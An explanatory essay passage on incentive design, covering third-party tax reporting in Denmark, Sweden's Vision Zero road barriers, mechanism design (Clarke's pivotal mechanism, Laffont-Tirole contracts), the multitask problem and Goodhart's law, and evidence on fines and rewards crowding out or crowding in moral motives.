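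In the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven and colleagues report that people evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and on 37 percent of the income that third parties did not report. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income. These figures imply that Danes hid about 2 percent of their income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the hidden income came from the other 5 percent.

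The tax authority will almost certainly question an employee who understates her salary, because her figure won't match the one her employer reports. She would need the employer's help to hide the income, and the employer usually wants to declare her wages so it can deduct them from its taxable profit. Third-party reporting raises the chance of detection from a few percent to nearly 100 percent, so a modest penalty is enough to deter evasion.

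The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen people a letter threatening an audit. Recipients declared more of the income that only they reported, and NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* describes the resulting revenue as substantial. The letters that appealed to Minnesota taxpayers' sense of duty had achieved little or nothing, but the Danish letters worked because they changed people's estimate of the risk of being audited.

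Kleven and colleagues conclude that low evasion in rich countries is due more to this kind of reporting than to a moral reluctance to cheat. The comparison is imperfect because people who want to cheat may choose self-employment, and auditors rarely find all the cash a business has hidden. Danes also declared nearly two-thirds of the income that only they knew about, which fear of an audit may not fully explain. Even so, the gap between 0.3 and 37 percent is so large that differences in honesty probably don't explain most of it.

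### Roads that allow for mistakes

Prices and penalties influence people who weigh up their actions, which a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel cannot do. In October 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy with the long-term aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Its planners assume that drivers will always make mistakes, and they hold the people who design roads and vehicles partly responsible for the consequences. Where cars and pedestrians mix, for example, planners favour a limit of 30 kilometres an hour, because most people survive being hit at that speed.

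Sweden's best-known road design is the "2+1" layout. Engineers divide a wide two-lane road into three lanes, give the middle lane to each direction in turn for overtaking, and separate opposing traffic with a steel cable barrier. A driver who drifts across the road hits the cable instead of an oncoming lorry. The barrier protects both careful and careless drivers without appealing to their consciences or changing what they pay.

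According to official statistics, deaths on Swedish roads fell by 51 percent between 1997 and 2010, from 541 to 266. Deaths in Great Britain, which had not adopted Vision Zero, fell by 49 percent over the same years, from 3,599 to 1,850. Cars became safer everywhere in that period, the recession after 2008 reduced traffic, and Sweden stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010. The Swedish total therefore can't show how much Vision Zero contributed. Britain had its own speed cameras and safer road designs, so the comparison doesn't show that such measures are useless. Sweden's progress has also slowed, with 204 deaths in 2020 and 229 in 2023.

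Parliament's declaration had no visible effect at first, and deaths rose to 591 in 2000. The large fall came later, as Sweden built more barriers and installed hundreds of speed cameras, which raise the chance of catching speeding drivers on the most dangerous stretches. The evidence is much stronger for the barriers than for the policy as a whole. In 2009 Arne Carlsson, of the Swedish road research institute VTI, estimated that they had cut deaths on the rebuilt roads by about three-quarters. Chance is unlikely to account for a fall of that size, although authorities tend to start with roads that have had a few bad years, and some of those would have improved by chance.

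## Designing rules when people hide information or effort

A government that wants to tax pollution at exactly the harm it does must measure that harm, but the people who know most about it often gain by lying. Residents may exaggerate how much the smoke bothers them if they expect to pay nothing for cleaner air, and understate it if they expect to be charged. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that this problem would prevent public goods from being provided efficiently. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) quotes his remark that one could imagine training a whole community to state its preferences honestly, but that any one member could still gain by breaking the rule. An appeal for honest answers therefore has the same weakness as an appeal for contributions.

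Mechanism design is the theory of choosing rules so that people who pursue their own aims produce a desired result. Economists in this field look for rules under which an honest answer is also the most profitable.

### Why designers can concentrate on honest answers

Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns them into an outcome. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the rule determines who gets the painting and what they pay. In 1972 Hurwicz extended the theory to account for people's reasons for sending false messages, which made it widely useful, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). Rules are incentive compatible if each person does best by telling the truth or acting as the designer intends. In Hurwicz's strict version, honesty has to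 be the best choice whatever the others do. Later economists often required only that honesty be best when the others are honest too.

People can hide both what they know and what they do. A car insurer can't see how often a new customer has nearly crashed, or how carefully she will drive once she has a policy. Economists use the term adverse selection for the difficulty of getting people to share information, and moral hazard for the difficulty of getting them to make an effort that nobody can observe. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) treats both problems, along with limited resources, as limits on what a society can achieve.

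Nobody could test every possible set of rules, but the revelation principle makes this unnecessary. Whatever a set of rules achieves when everyone plays their best strategy can also be achieved by incentive-compatible rules, under which people do best by answering honestly. Suppose a painting is auctioned, the winner pays her bid, and each bidder does best by bidding half of what the painting is worth to her. The auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their true values and halve the figures for them. Lying would then have the same effect as changing a bid in the original auction, so no bidder would gain from it. The same person wins and pays the same price. A designer can therefore show that a goal is unreachable under any rules by showing that no incentive-compatible rules reach it.

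The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several economists, including Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, extended it independently, and Myerson later generalised it to cover hidden effort. Leonid Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics.

### Clarke's pivotal mechanism

Samuelson's pessimism lasted until 1971, when Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* described a way to get people to state honestly what a public good is worth to them. Theodore Groves independently found much the same method. The method is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no decision.

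Three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cal, are thinking of draining a shared field. The work costs 90, which they would split equally. It is worth 70 to Ann, 20 to Ben and 10 to Cal, but each knows only their own figure. Each reports a net value, which is what the work is worth to them minus their 30 share of the cost, and they go ahead if the reports add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision also pays a charge equal to the net loss this causes the other two.

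| Neighbour | Value | Net value | Sum of the other two | Decision without this report | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 | +40 | −30 | no | 30 |
| Ben | 20 | −10 | +20 | yes | 0 |
| Cal | 10 | −20 | +30 | yes | 0 |

The honest reports add up to +10, so the neighbours drain the field. A majority vote would have rejected the work by two to one, although it is worth 100 and costs 90. Ann is pivotal, meaning her report changes the decision. She pays her 30 share of the cost plus a charge of 30, and the work is worth 70 to her, so she gains 10.

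Ann can't lower her charge by pretending to care less. It depends only on what Ben and Cal report, so she pays 30 if she reports any net value above 30. If she reports less than 30, the work doesn't happen and she loses her gain of 10.

Cal loses 20 if the work goes ahead, so he wants to block it. If he exaggerates and reports −25, the total is still positive and he is no better off. To block the work, he has to report a loss of more than 30. But then he becomes pivotal and owes 30, the net benefit Ann and Ben would have had, to avoid a loss of 20. In *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, Tideman and Tullock (1976) describe the general rule as letting each voter change the outcome by paying what the change costs everyone else. Voters who report their true values change the outcome exactly when the change is worth that payment to them.

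The same principle works in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Tideman and Plassmann point out that the two methods are identical when the decision is which of two bidders gets a single item. The winner's bid determines whether she gets the item, but the price she pays is the amount the loser bid.

Cal gets no compensation for his loss of 20. If the neighbours promised to compensate him for any loss, he would have a reason to exaggerate it. The method also weights preferences by willingness to pay, so a rich resident's mild wish can outweigh a poor resident's urgent need. Tideman and Tullock thought a community would want constitutional limits on what it could decide this way, for example to stop it from turning someone's house into a park without reasonable compensation.

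### The charge that nobody can have back

Ann's 30 is left over because the three equal shares already cover the cost of the work. If the neighbours divide it equally, each gets 10 back, but Cal can now gain by reporting −29 instead of −20. The reports then add up to +1, so the work still goes ahead, but Ann's charge rises to 39 and Cal's refund to 13. Ben has a similar reason to report −19. If both exaggerate, the total is −8 and the neighbours reject work that would have benefited them as a group. Giving the money only to Ben and Cal would strengthen their reason to exaggerate, and returning it to Ann would let her impose projects on the others without paying a charge.

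To keep everyone honest, the group has to destroy the money or give it to outsiders. Tideman and Tullock suggested that two communities could swap their surpluses. Martin Bailey proposed in 1997 to base each person's refund on the surplus the group would have collected without that person, so that nobody can influence their own refund. For three people, the refund is a quarter of that hypothetical surplus. Ben would get 5, Cal 2.5 and Ann nothing, which leaves 22.5 of the 30 unspent. Mark Walker proved in 1980 that if a rule makes honesty the best choice whatever others do and always reaches the efficient decision, it cannot guarantee that the money coming in equals the money going out.

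The surplus matters much less in a large group, where one person's report seldom changes much. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all Americans used Clarke's method to set the annual federal budget, their charges would total only about $2,000. But a citizen with so little influence has almost no reason to work out what the budget is worth to her, or to answer at all.

Quadratic voting gives up exact efficiency to balance the budget. People buy votes for the option they prefer, and the total price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, someone who cares twice as much about the result buys about twice as many votes. Each person's payment is then divided equally among everyone else, so no one can increase their own refund by buying more votes. Tideman and Plassmann explain that this leads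 to an approximately efficient decision in large electorates whose members agree on how likely one more vote is to be decisive.

Clarke's rule can also charge people when nothing gets built. If the drainage work would spoil Cal's view, making his true net value −35, he would rightly block it and still owe 30. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell proposes a modified version that avoids this and nearly balances its budget in large populations, provided the government has the power to tax.

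### Collusion, refusal and failed bargains

Clarke's method protects the group against one liar at a time. Suppose Ben and Cal agree that each will report −50. The total is −60, so the project doesn't happen. Without Ben's report the total would still be negative, at −10, and the same is true without Cal's, so neither is pivotal and they block the project without paying anything. Their agreement doesn't need to be binding, because once each expects the other to report −50, neither can gain by reporting truthfully.

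This example shows why incentive compatibility may not be enough. It ensures that everyone can be honest without being worse off for it, but the same rules may allow other equilibria with bad results. In 1977 Maskin worked out when a designer can write rules whose equilibria all lead to the desired outcome, and economists call the resulting field implementation theory.

A designer also has to consider whether people may refuse to take part. Cal would do better to stay out of the drainage scheme if he could. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, if everyone has to consent and people's values are private, the chance of funding a public project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project would make them all better off, because each person hopes to pay less by claiming not to want it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives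 the example of English villages, which agreed to drain marshes and enclose open fields much earlier than French ones, arguably because French villages required unanimity. This may partly explain why farming productivity grew faster in England than in France between 1600 and 1800, though the two countries differed in many other ways.

Private information can prevent a bargain even between two people. In Myerson's example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a possible buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and neither person knows the other's value. Both can gain from a sale unless the object is worth $80 to the owner and $20 to the buyer.

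Suppose a mediator asks the owner and the buyer for their values and sets the price halfway between them. An owner who values the object at $0 and says so will sell for $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, and makes $30 on average. If he claims his value is $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer for $90, so he makes $45 on average. He therefore lies, and so does a buyer who values the object at $100. If both lie, there is no sale, although the object is worth $100 more to the buyer than to the owner.

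The mediator can restore honesty by sometimes cancelling a beneficial sale. Under the best plan that treats owner and buyer alike, a $0 owner and a $20 buyer trade at $20, and an $80 owner and a $100 buyer trade at $80, but the mediator randomly cancels one in six of these sales. A $0 owner who pretends to have a value of $80 gives up any sale to the $20 buyer and risks losing the sale to the $100 buyer. He earns $33.33 on average whether or not he lies, so he has no reason to lie. The drawback is that one beneficial sale in nine never takes place.

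Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983. When the owner's and buyer's possible values overlap, no mechanism can bring about every beneficial sale if both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. This limits what a government can expect from bargaining between a polluter and a neighbour, even if the law makes clear who owns the right to the air.

In a market for ordinary goods, this problem shrinks as the number of traders grows, because a seller who asks too much loses the customer to someone else. With public goods, growth often makes the problem worse, because each person's stated value has less effect on the outcome and everyone still has a reason to understate it. A large society can therefore rely on voluntary exchange much more safely for bread than for flood defences, which usually need compulsory taxes.

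### Contracts for a firm that knows its own costs

Regulators face both hidden information and hidden effort. A water company knows more than its regulator about what its pipes should cost, and only its managers know how hard they are trying to save money. In 1986 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how a regulator should pay such a firm. In their model, described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the regulator can observe the final cost but can't tell whether a low cost came from effort or from favourable conditions.

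An example with invented numbers shows the problem. A government needs a treatment plant that only one firm can build. The firm is equally likely to be low-cost or high-cost. With no effort to economise, a low-cost firm would spend $90 million and a high-cost firm $100 million. Either can save up to $20 million through closer management. The first million saved takes almost no effort, but each further million takes more, and saving the twentieth is as burdensome to the managers as losing $1 million. The total effort of saving $20 million is as burdensome to them as losing $10 million.

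If the government reimburses every cost, the firm has no reason to economise. If the government offers a fixed price, the firm keeps whatever it saves and so makes the full effort. But the price has to be $90 million, or a high-cost firm would refuse the job. A low-cost firm then spends $70 million, puts in $10 million worth of effort, and keeps the remaining $10 million as profit.

Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts. Here the government offers either a fixed price of $85 million or $47.5 million plus half of the plant's final cost.

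| What the government offers | Pays a low-cost firm | Pays a high-cost firm | Average payment | Low-cost firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement | $90m | $100m | $95m | $0 |
| Fixed price only | $90m | $90m | $90m | $10m |
| Menu | $85m | $92.5m | $88.75m | $5m |

A high-cost firm would lose $5 million at the fixed price, so it chooses to share its costs. Since it keeps only half of each saving, it stops cutting costs once it has saved $10 million, which takes effort worth $2.5 million. The plant costs $90 million and the government pays $92.5 million, which just covers the cost and the effort.

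A low-cost firm could pretend to have high costs and choose the same contract. It would then spend $80 million, receive $87.5 million and make $5 million after counting its effort. To persuade it to take the fixed price instead, the government has to let it make at least $5 million that way too, which is why the fixed price is $85 million and not $80 million. At exactly $85 million the firm is indifferent between the two contracts, and a slightly higher price would make it prefer the fixed price. The government can then tell which type the firm is from the contract it chooses.

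The government pays the $5 million because it does not know each firm's costs. If it did, it could pay $80 million or $90 million, an average of $85 million. Without that knowledge, it can still reduce the low-cost firm's profit by reimbursing more of the high-cost firm's spending, which leaves less to gain from pretending to have high costs. But the high-cost firm would then economise less. With these numbers, the average payment is lowest when the high-cost firm bears half of its costs. The government accepts some waste by that firm in order to give the low-cost firm less profit.

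Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, offered electricity distribution companies a menu of this kind in its 2004 price review. Regulators elsewhere have more often used a price cap, which works like a fixed price because the company keeps what it saves. Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, writes that stronger incentives corrected the very poor cost performance of traditional regulation, but warns that they need safeguards.

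One safeguard is a promise on price that the regulator will keep. Once a firm has revealed that its costs are low, the public may see its profit as excessive and demand a lower price. If managers expect the regulator to give in, they will avoid revealing low costs. Tirole therefore recommends an agency that is independent of both public opinion and the industry, since the prospect of large profits gives firms more reason to try to capture the agency. The other safeguard is closer inspection of quality, because a firm that keeps every dollar it saves can cut costs by lowering quality, for example by using thinner pipes, as well as by managing the work better.

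### Two tasks and one measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the general form of this quality problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. When the employer rewards a measurable task, the worker gives up more reward for every hour she spends on the other tasks.

One of their examples was a teacher whose school pays her according to pupils' test results. Suppose she willingly spends 8 extra hours a week on preparation, and doesn't mind how she divides them between drilling pupils for the test and teaching them to reason, which the test doesn't measure. Each task has diminishing returns, with pupils gaining 10 times the square root of the hours she spends on it. On a flat salary, she divides the time equally, as the head teacher asks. The table compares this with two sizes of bonus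 for test results.

| Pay | Hours on drilling | Hours on reasoning | Gain on the test | Gain in reasoning | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Small bonus | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Large bonus | 16 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The small bonus makes the teacher work an extra hour and raises the gain on the test by half, but pupils learn a quarter less in total. The test results alone would make the bonus look like a success. Even the large bonus, which doubles her hours, only returns total learning to its level before any bonus, and the school has to pay for it.

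The flat salary works well here because the teacher would work for 8 hours anyway. In this example, a bonus increases the total gain only if it more than doubles the hours she would have worked without it. If she would have worked for only one hour, a bonus that added two more would leave pupils better off even though they learned no reasoning. In the model, weak incentives therefore work best when people do a reasonable amount unprompted, an important part of the work is hard to measure, and time spent on one task leaves less for another.

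In a study published in 2010, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested a bonus like this in 50 randomly chosen primary schools in rural Kenya. Teachers could win prizes if their pupils did well in district exams. Scores rose in the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not in other exams, and the gains disappeared after the programme ended. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions but didn't come to work more often or set more homework. This fits the two-task model well, although other trials of teacher bonuses have found broader improvements.

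### Goodhart's law and a sales target

Sometimes people improve a measure without doing more of the work it is meant to represent. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted each household to use more of its products because customers with several accounts tended to be profitable and loyal. By the mid-2010s it reported an average of about six products per household and aimed for eight. Branch staff had sales quotas, could earn bonuses for meeting them and risked losing their jobs if they didn't.

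Many Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million. The bank's analysis had found that staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards without permission. It had dismissed some 5,300 employees over about five years for improper sales. A wider review in 2017 raised the number of possibly unauthorised accounts to as many as 3.5 million, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

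Before the quotas gave staff a reason to open accounts that nobody wanted, the number of accounts was a fair sign of a good relationship with a customer. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed a similar problem in monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had looked reliable tended to break down once governments relied on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

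How badly a target distorts a measure depends on how easily people can change the number without doing what the designer wants, so that wording of Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. A bank clerk could add an account in a few minutes without the customer knowing. A household can't easily lower its water meter reading except by using less water, and a driver can't avoid New York's toll cameras by filling in a form differently. Third-party reports of income in Denmark were hard to game for the same reason. Goodhart's law is a bigger problem for incentives in teaching, policing or medical care, where the available numbers capture only part of the job.

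### Why weak incentives can be the best choice

If a strong incentive leads workers to neglect part of their job, their employer might try to measure that part as well. This helps only if the new measure is reasonably accurate. Suppose a school pays a teacher for test results and also for an inspector's rating of how well her pupils reason. It has to make an hour on either task equally rewarding, or she will neglect the worse-paid one. But if the ratings depend largely on luck, a large bonus for them makes her pay unpredictable, and the school has to raise her average pay to make up for it. The school may then do better to keep both bonuses small, even though it can measure test results precisely.

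Holmström and Milgrom also suggested changing the job instead of the pay. A school could hire tutors for test practice and pay them by results, while the class teacher earned a flat salary for everything else. The tutors would then have no other task to neglect. This works less well when doing one task helps with the other, as when a teacher learns from marking tests which ideas her pupils have misunderstood. Employers can also forbid activities that compete with the job, such as private work during office hours, which removes a temptation without tying pay to results.

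A request has more influence when incentives are weak. In the two-task example, the teacher on a flat salary divides her hours as the head teacher asks because she loses no pay by doing so. Once the school pays for test results, she gives up part of a bonus for every hour she spends on reasoning, so the same request is harder to follow. Her concern for her pupils may be unchanged, although in practice a bonus can also change how people see their work. A smaller bonus would make the request easier to follow by reducing the money she gives up, which repeating the request would not do.

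## When incentives weaken moral motives, and when they strengthen them

Simple incentive design assumes that incentives and moral motives have separate effects that add together. On this assumption, a fine affects behaviour only by changing what an act costs, and people's values stay the same. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption and review evidence that it often fails. When an incentive weakens a moral motive, economists say it crowds the motive out.

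Suppose that 60 of every 100 households in a town sort their rubbish because they think they should. If nobody's values changed, a small payment per bag would persuade another 10. But if the payment also leads 13 of the original 60 to see sorting as a badly paid job and stop, only 57 households sort, fewer than before the town started paying. If only 6 stopped, 64 would sort, and the payment would look like a success even though crowding out had cancelled more than half of its effect. To detect crowding out, researchers have to compare the result with what the incentive would have achieved if values had stayed the same.

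Bowles and Polanía-Reyes make this comparison with data from an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala. In it, 192 German students played a public goods game in which even a selfish player would contribute something. In some groups, the highest contributor also received a bonus.

| Bonus | Selfish player would give | Expected if motives add up | Students gave | Given beyond self-interest |
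|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 12.0 |
| Low | 30 | 42.0 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
| High | 50 | 62.0 | 53.1 | 3.1 |

The high bonus raised contributions but eliminated about three-quarters of what students gave beyond what served their own interest. Some of the loss came from having any bonus at all. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that a bonus close to zero would have lowered contributions from 37 to 34.6.

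### The day-care fine

In the best-known case, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000, *A Fine is a Price*) counted late collections at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. From week 5, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. They announced the fine on the notice board and added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre per week.

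| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–8, fine | Weeks 9–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

At centres with about 34 children each, late collections rose from roughly 5 percent of the total to 11 percent under the fine, and they stayed high after it ended. Most parents still came on time.

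Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that, they have to assume that people who have started to treat something as a commodity continue to do so.

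The other explanation, which doesn't involve moral motives, is that the fine taught parents how little they risked by being late. The contract with parents didn't mention lateness, so they may have feared that a manager would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling their child. A 10-shekel fine suggested that the manager was mild and that nothing worse would happen. Removing the fine did not bring the fear back. If this is right, the most famous example of crowding out is not evidence that fines weaken moral motives.

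Later evidence on such fines suggests the opposite. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*). In the initial results, people expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not change. But people may not predict their own behaviour accurately.

A real fine succeeded in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate that late collections from the town's 32 after-school centres fell by 40 percent, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They extrapolated the 2012 figure from the 11 centres that had kept complete records, and they had no comparison group. Between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, total lateness at those 11 centres fell by 42 percent, but it rose at three of them.

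The French town charged parents for every quarter of an hour they were late, from €1 for the poorest families to €10 for the richest. A working group that included parents spent a year designing the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The town also reserved the right to exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late but didn't specify when it would do so, which meant parents couldn't assume that a fine was the worst penalty. The French scheme differed from the Israeli one in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

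### Paying for blood

The British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss made the most influential claim about crowding out in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared Britain's system of unpaid blood donation with the American system, which bought some of its blood. He argued that payment would discourage people who gave out of altruism and attract people with a reason to hide an infection. For decades, the World Health Organization's guidelines opposed economic rewards for donors, largely because of these two concerns.

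Field evidence has since contradicted much of this. Macis describes a 2013 review, written with Nicola Lacetera and Robert Slonim, of studies of actual donors in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. Of 19 rewards, ranging from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, 18 increased donations. Only a free cholesterol test had no effect, although people in earlier surveys had named such tests among the rewards they would like most. The studies that could check blood safety found no decline. The day off had a particularly large effect. *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*, from the University of Toronto Mississauga, reports that it raised yearly donations in Italy by 40 percent.

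The total supply of blood may grow by less than these results suggest. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that much of the increase at drives with rewards came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered none. The count of 18 successes may also make small gifts look more reliable than they are. In the Argentine trial, only the higher-valued rewards brought in more blood (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*).

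The studies are strong evidence against Titmuss's prediction that rewards reduce donations, but weaker evidence about cash. The organisers did not present the rewards as payment, and donors usually received them just for turning up. Macis suggests people may have seen them as tokens of thanks. Some crowding out may also have occurred without showing up in the totals, as in the town where 64 households sorted their rubbish.

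### Distrust, changed meaning and lost image

An incentive can backfire by showing people what its designer thinks of them. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and docked the pay of anyone who took more. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and in the following year sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think anger at the new rules led many firefighters to abandon an ethic of working even when unwell. Some may instead have treated the 15 days as an allowance to use up.

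In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, an investor sent money to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to send back. Investors could threaten to fine partners who sent back less than the investor asked for. The third of investors who chose not to use the threat earned 50 percent more than those who used it. The threat did the most harm when the investor demanded most of the gains, and made no significant difference when the demand left the partner at least half. Resentment of unfair treatment would explain this pattern, but so would self-interest, because paying the fine may be cheaper than meeting a greedy demand.

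An incentive can also change how people see a situation. The economist Thomas Schelling remembered working in the White House in the early 1950s, when nobody objected if a late Friday meeting resumed on Saturday morning, because they all felt the work was important. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and Saturday meetings almost disappeared. In a 2004 study by James Heyman and Dan Ariely, people said they would be less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate payment. Once money is offered, people seem to consider whether the job is worth their time, and to decide that it isn't if the payment is small.

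Finally, a reward can spoil the good impression that a generous act makes. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model of this in 2006. If a person does an amount *a* of some good deed and receives a reward of *y* per unit, her payoff is

*v* × *a* + *m* × *y* × *a* − *C*(*a*) + *x* × [*g* × E(*v*) − *h* × E(*m*)].

The first term is her intrinsic satisfaction, where *v* measures how much she cares about the deed itself. The second is the material reward, weighted by *m*, which measures how much she cares about money. *C*(*a*) is the time and effort the deed takes. The last term is her image. E(*v*) is how generous other people think she is, and E(*m*) is how greedy, given what she did and what she received for it. *g* measures how much she wants to look generous, *h* how much she wants to avoid looking greedy, and *x* how visible the deed is. A larger reward raises the second term, but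 it can lower the last one by giving observers a selfish explanation for what she did.

Some invented numbers show the result. Suppose that giving blood costs a woman 5 in time and discomfort and gives her satisfaction worth 2.

| Reward | Image if others know | Total if others know | Total if nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

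When others know, a donor who cares about her image gives for no reward or a large one, but not for a small one. When nobody knows, her image is not at stake, so each increase in the reward makes giving more attractive. Jeffrey Carpenter and Caitlin Knowles Myers found some support for this among 217 volunteer firefighters. Small payments increased turnout among those who cared little about their image but had no effect on those who cared more.

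### When incentives strengthen moral motives

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Crowding out was more common, but 31 percent of the experiments found the opposite effect, crowding in, where an incentive strengthens people's moral motives. We can't infer from these shares how often either effect happens in ordinary life, because the experiments all involved sharing or cooperating. People usually have a moral motive in those situations, but they may not when shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

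Juan Camilo Cárdenas found that a small fine strengthened moral motives, an effect called crowding in, among Colombian villagers who depended on local forests, fisheries or water. They played a game in which each person decided how much to take from a shared resource. Without a fine, they took 44 percent less than a selfish player would have. A small fine lowered the amount a selfish player would take, and the villagers took 55 percent less than that lower amount. A larger fine had almost no further effect. Cárdenas concluded that the fine worked mainly as a reminder that overuse harmed everyone.

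Fines can also reassure people who are willing to cooperate as long as others do. Students at Hokkaido University gave more to a public good when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though they themselves would not be. They had less reason to fear that others would exploit them.

A fine may signal a duty even when it is too small to matter financially. When parts of Switzerland abolished a negligible fine for not voting, turnout fell significantly. Postal voting did not raise turnout, even though it saved people much more trouble than abolishing the fine did. The signal also depends on who receives it. In one trust game, giving investors the power to punish partners who betrayed them made Saudi investors more likely to trust and American investors less likely to. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021), in *Deviant or Wrong?*, found that a weak penalty increased reciprocity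 only when combined with a message about what most people thought was right, and only when complying was cheap.

Governments should sometimes respond to crowding out by using incentives more, although Titmuss inferred that they should use them less. A larger incentive can make up for the motivation that crowding out removes. In the German experiment, the low bonus had no significant effect on contributions, while the high bonus raised them by 16 units. If the harm comes from what an incentive seems to mean, a government can also keep the same incentive and explain it better. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes recommend explaining how the change benefits society, so that people are more likely to support it than to take offence.

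### Do rules for knaves produce knaves?

Hume's maxim was that a constitution should suppose every man a knave. This precaution is harmless only if the rules don't change people's characters, and Samuel Bowles argues in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that rules designed for knaves may turn people into knaves. Kranton (2021) explains in a review of the book that Bowles wants policymakers to consider incentives and social motives together, because each affects how well the other works.

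Bowles and Sung-Ha Hwang have modelled how this could happen over a generation. People tend to adopt the values they think are common. Suppose that 60 percent of a town's residents are public-spirited and visibly help to maintain its parks. If the town starts paying helpers, onlookers may think some of them help for the money and conclude that only 40 percent of residents are public-spirited. A young person who adopts the values of the apparent majority will now grow up selfish. The payment also has a direct effect in the other direction, because it offsets some of what public-spirited people give up by helping. Whether their number grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger.

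The evidence for lasting harm is limited. Stephan Meier studied a scheme at a Swiss university that matched students' donations to two hardship funds for one semester. Donations rose during the scheme, but afterwards the students who had received the offer were substantially less likely to give, and the funds had no net gain. In an Australian experiment, a compulsory minimum raised contributions to a public good while it applied, but after it ended, contributions were 20 percent lower than before it began. Neither study shows what happens to values over decades.

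There is also evidence against Bowles's worry. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had 1,128 people in 15 small-scale societies divide money with a stranger, and people made more generous offers in societies that bought and sold more. If constant exposure to prices made people selfish, those societies should have made less generous offers. Henrich and colleagues suggest that trade may teach people that dealing fairly with strangers benefits both sides.

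Boston Review's *The Moral Economy* objects to Bowles's remedy on political grounds. A lawmaker could design incentives wisely, with full regard for citizens' values, and still treat citizens as passive objects of policy. Bowles admires Aristotle's good legislator, but Aristotle thought that citizens should also share in governing.

### Rewards that weaken social pressure

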